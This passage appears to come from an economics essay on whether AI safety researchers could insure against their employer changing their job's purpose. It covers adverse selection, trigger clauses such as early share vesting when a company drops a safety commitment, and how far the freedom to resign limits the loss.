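Insurers prefer losses that happen at a definite time, that the customer can't cause, and whose size somebody can check. They also want many customers who won't all claim at once. A house fire meets these conditions fairly well, but a change of purpose fails all of them to some degree. The last is a particular problem because one decision by a chief executive or a minister could lead everyone on a team to claim.

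Customers would also know more about their own risk than the insurer does. A researcher who had just heard about a coming reorganisation would be keen to buy a policy, while one at a stable institute would not bother. The insurer would have to raise the premium to cover its costs, which would drive away more of the low-risk customers. Anyone who had already decided to leave for better pay would also have a reason to claim that the job's purpose had changed.

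Even for unemployment, private insurers sell little cover, partly because the people most likely to lose their jobs would be the first to buy it. Governments avoid this problem by making the insurance compulsory, which is workable because an official can usually establish whether someone lost a job and what it paid. A compulsory scheme for lost purpose would still need someone to decide whether a job had lost its purpose, which is harder to establish.

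A more promising approach is to pay out on an event that anyone can check, even if it is only roughly connected with the loss. Some earthquake policies, for example, pay a fixed sum when shaking reaches a set strength, whether or not the customer's house is damaged. An AI company could promise that a researcher's shares would vest early if the company withdrew a named commitment from its safety framework or stopped giving the researcher's team pre-release access to models. In the example, early vesting would save the researcher $50,000 and reduce the yearly cost of the risk from $11,000 to $6,000. If the event also alerted the researcher after six months instead of 18, the yearly cost would fall to $2,000.

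Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause would have been a clear trigger for such a clause, since the company announced it. But the clause would have paid employees who agreed with the decision as well as those who felt betrayed. It would have paid OpenAI's economists nothing if they had merely found it harder to publish. An employer could also avoid the trigger by keeping the written commitment but giving the team less time to carry it out.

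Even so, an imperfect clause may be worth having. Staff can negotiate it before they join, when the employer most wants them and neither side knows who will benefit. It also makes the employer pay a modest amount for breaking a promise, when it would otherwise owe nothing under the contract.

### Does the freedom to resign cap the loss?

An economist might reply that this overstates the problem. Laid-off employees can't choose to keep the job, but employees who dislike a new purpose can leave as soon as they notice it. The researcher in the example would then stop giving up $40,000 a year. However much they valued the purpose, their loss would be limited to what they had already lost by that day, plus the cost of leaving.

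Davis and von Wachter excluded people who quit and people who lost their jobs in smaller layoffs from their main comparison. They report that this mixed group had smaller and shorter-lasting losses than the men in mass layoffs. AI researchers with good offers from other employers could do better still. For them, the freedom to resign may well make a change in their job's purpose less costly than a layoff in a bad year.

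But the cap only starts to work once the researcher has noticed the change. By then they have already lost $60,000, and resigning doesn't bring back the 18 months of work. Leaving costs another $50,000 in shares, which may be enough to keep them there, though a colleague who saw them stay would conclude that they were content. If the shares would all vest within a year, staying for that year costs only $40,000 in pay given up for nothing, so staying is the better choice if money is all that matters to them. The total loss is then $100,000, and the risk costs $10,000 a year instead of $11,000. Being free to resign helps only by letting them choose the smaller loss.

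The cap also depends on having somewhere better to go. A laid-off researcher mainly needs another salary, which a bank or a software company can provide. One who leaves because the job's purpose changed wants to find the original purpose elsewhere, and there may be only a handful of employers with models advanced enough for the work. If competition pushes several of them to change the purpose of this work at about the same time, the researcher can recover the $40,000 a year by resigning, but not the purpose they had been giving it up for.

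If an employer would pay the full $300,000, a researcher can avoid part of the risk by taking that salary and giving the extra $40,000 to a cause each year. If they lose confidence in one organisation, they can switch their donations to another within a month, without forfeiting any shares. They would still spend their working hours on whatever the employer chose, so this protects the money better than the career. It also doesn't help at a non-profit or government institute that can't afford the higher salary.
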